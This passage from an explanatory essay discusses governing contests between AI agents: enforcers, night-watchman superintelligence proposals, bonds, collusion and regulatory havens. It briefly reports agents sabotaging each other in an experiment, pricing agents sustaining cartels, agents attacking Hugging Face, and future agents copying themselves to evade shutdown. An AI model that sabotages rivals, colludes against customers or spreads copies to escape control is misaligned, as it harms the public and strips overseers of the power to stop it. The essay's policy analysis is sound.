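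Some existing laws also apply, though none was designed for contests between agents. Banks must check their customers' identities, American cardholders can dispute fraudulent charges, and the European Union's AI Act includes a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. *Virtual Agent Economies* mentions the possibility of a ban on dealing with unregistered agents, which would go much further than these rules.

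Most of the more ambitious measures are still proposals. *Distributional AGI Safety* said in December 2025 that many of its proposals were not yet fully developed. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends small trials, such as one in which agents manage a university's electricity. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends that developers test agents in groups as well as alone, and Anthropic's 2026 experiments are a step toward this.

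### Should there be a common enforcer?

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) imagines a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten keep fishing and come home with a full catch. If nobody punishes the ten, more captains will ignore the next warning. Bariach and Law compare populations of agents to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people live in constant conflict because no common power restrains them. Hobbes's solution was for everyone to give up some freedom to a sovereign.

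The comparison fits agents that nobody can identify or shut down. But most current agents run on company-owned computers in countries with courts. A site's owner can often remove the cause of a conflict. In Anthropic's server experiment, an administrator could have given each agent its own copy of the program and no access to the other copies. The users would still have had to choose one version, but the agents couldn't have sabotaged each other.

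Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a far more powerful enforcer for future space colonies. News of an attack could take millions of years to reach other galaxies, too late for anyone to intervene. Every probe would therefore carry a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) that could overrule everyone in its colony. It would protect property and prevent acts that could destroy the universe or cause suffering on a vast scale. It could also enforce contracts between distant colonies and prevent wasteful races to claim new resources. The colonists would govern themselves in all other matters.

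Forethought acknowledges serious drawbacks. The nightwatchmen would have to watch people closely, and a bad set of rules might last forever. If they all had the same design, one flaw could affect every colony. If each design had a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, 100 colonies sharing one design would face a 1% chance that all their nightwatchmen fail. With a different design in each colony, there would be a 63% chance that at least one fails. Variety is safer when a failure stays local, but not when a single rogue colony could destroy the rest. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow rules.

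A separate proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, applies the idea to countries on Earth. The United States and China, for example, might agree to build a superintelligent AI that prevented invasions and large terrorist attacks. It would also have to prevent anyone from building a rival system that could defeat it. Two sides may fight because neither can promise not to strike first, and this AI would address that problem. But one commenter points out that powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when some were available.

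Any enforcer strong enough to stop everyone else would be dangerous in the wrong hands. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people, or a group of AI agents, could take over central controls and turn them against others. One variant of the night-watchman proposal would divide the work among several systems that check each other, and another would have an American and a Chinese system oversee each other's countries. Neither variant covers what would happen if the systems disagreed.

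Practical arguments also favour leaving many decisions to separate markets and communities. Local groups may find it easier to agree on goals, and a failure in one market is less likely to spread. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites a study of traffic in which a planner that controlled most vehicles couldn't both make participation worthwhile for every driver and withstand competition. Decentralised competition was necessary for the best overall result. The study covers one traffic problem and doesn't show that competing groups would prevent a war.

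### Rules that help agents collude

The tools that prevent wasteful fights can also support a cartel. Most of the models in Tran and Yu's pricing tests didn't punish sellers that cut their prices. A bond would give the cartel a way to punish price cuts, because a seller that charged less than the agreed price would lose its deposit. Chan and colleagues warn that better cooperation among agents can harm people outside the group.

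Whether an agreement between agents helps or harms the public therefore depends on what it limits. If ten sellers each agree to send a customer no more than five messages, they save money and the customer gets less spam, but if they agree not to lower their prices, they gain at the customer's expense. An agreement between AI companies' agents not to build more powerful systems without better safeguards would be harder to judge, because it could protect the public from a disaster but also keep prices high. Competition law may prohibit such an agreement between rivals, so the companies might need a regulator to approve it or set the limit.

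Public price records help regulators find groups of supposedly independent sellers that move their prices together, but they also help cartels catch members who undercut the agreed price. A regulator could require sellers to report every price to it, then show their rivals only delayed averages.

### Copies and havens

Suppose nine of the ten sales agents pay the 30-cent fee, but the tenth runs in a country that doesn't charge it. A message costs the tenth agent 10 cents and the others 40 cents. By the Tullock formula, the tenth agent gets the order about 76% of the time instead of 10%. The other owners would have a strong reason to move their agents abroad, and any country that kept the fee would lose business.

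The messaging service can prevent this by charging for every message it delivers, wherever the sender is. Similarly, a marketplace can require a bond from every agent that wants to trade there. Such rules work best when agents need access to something that participating countries or companies control. They are much weaker when a contest can take place anywhere, as with research into dangerous weapons. For this reason, *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for international agreements with ways to verify that countries comply.

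An agent might also escape control by spreading copies of itself. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't copy their models' weights to other computers, so people could still have stopped them by cutting off the power. It expects that some future agents will run in too many places for anyone to shut them down this way. A court would then have no owner to fine and no single machine to seize, but companies could still refuse to sell such agents computing time or accept their payments. Most of these measures wouldn't work against an agent that ran on stolen computers and needed nothing from law-abiding companies.
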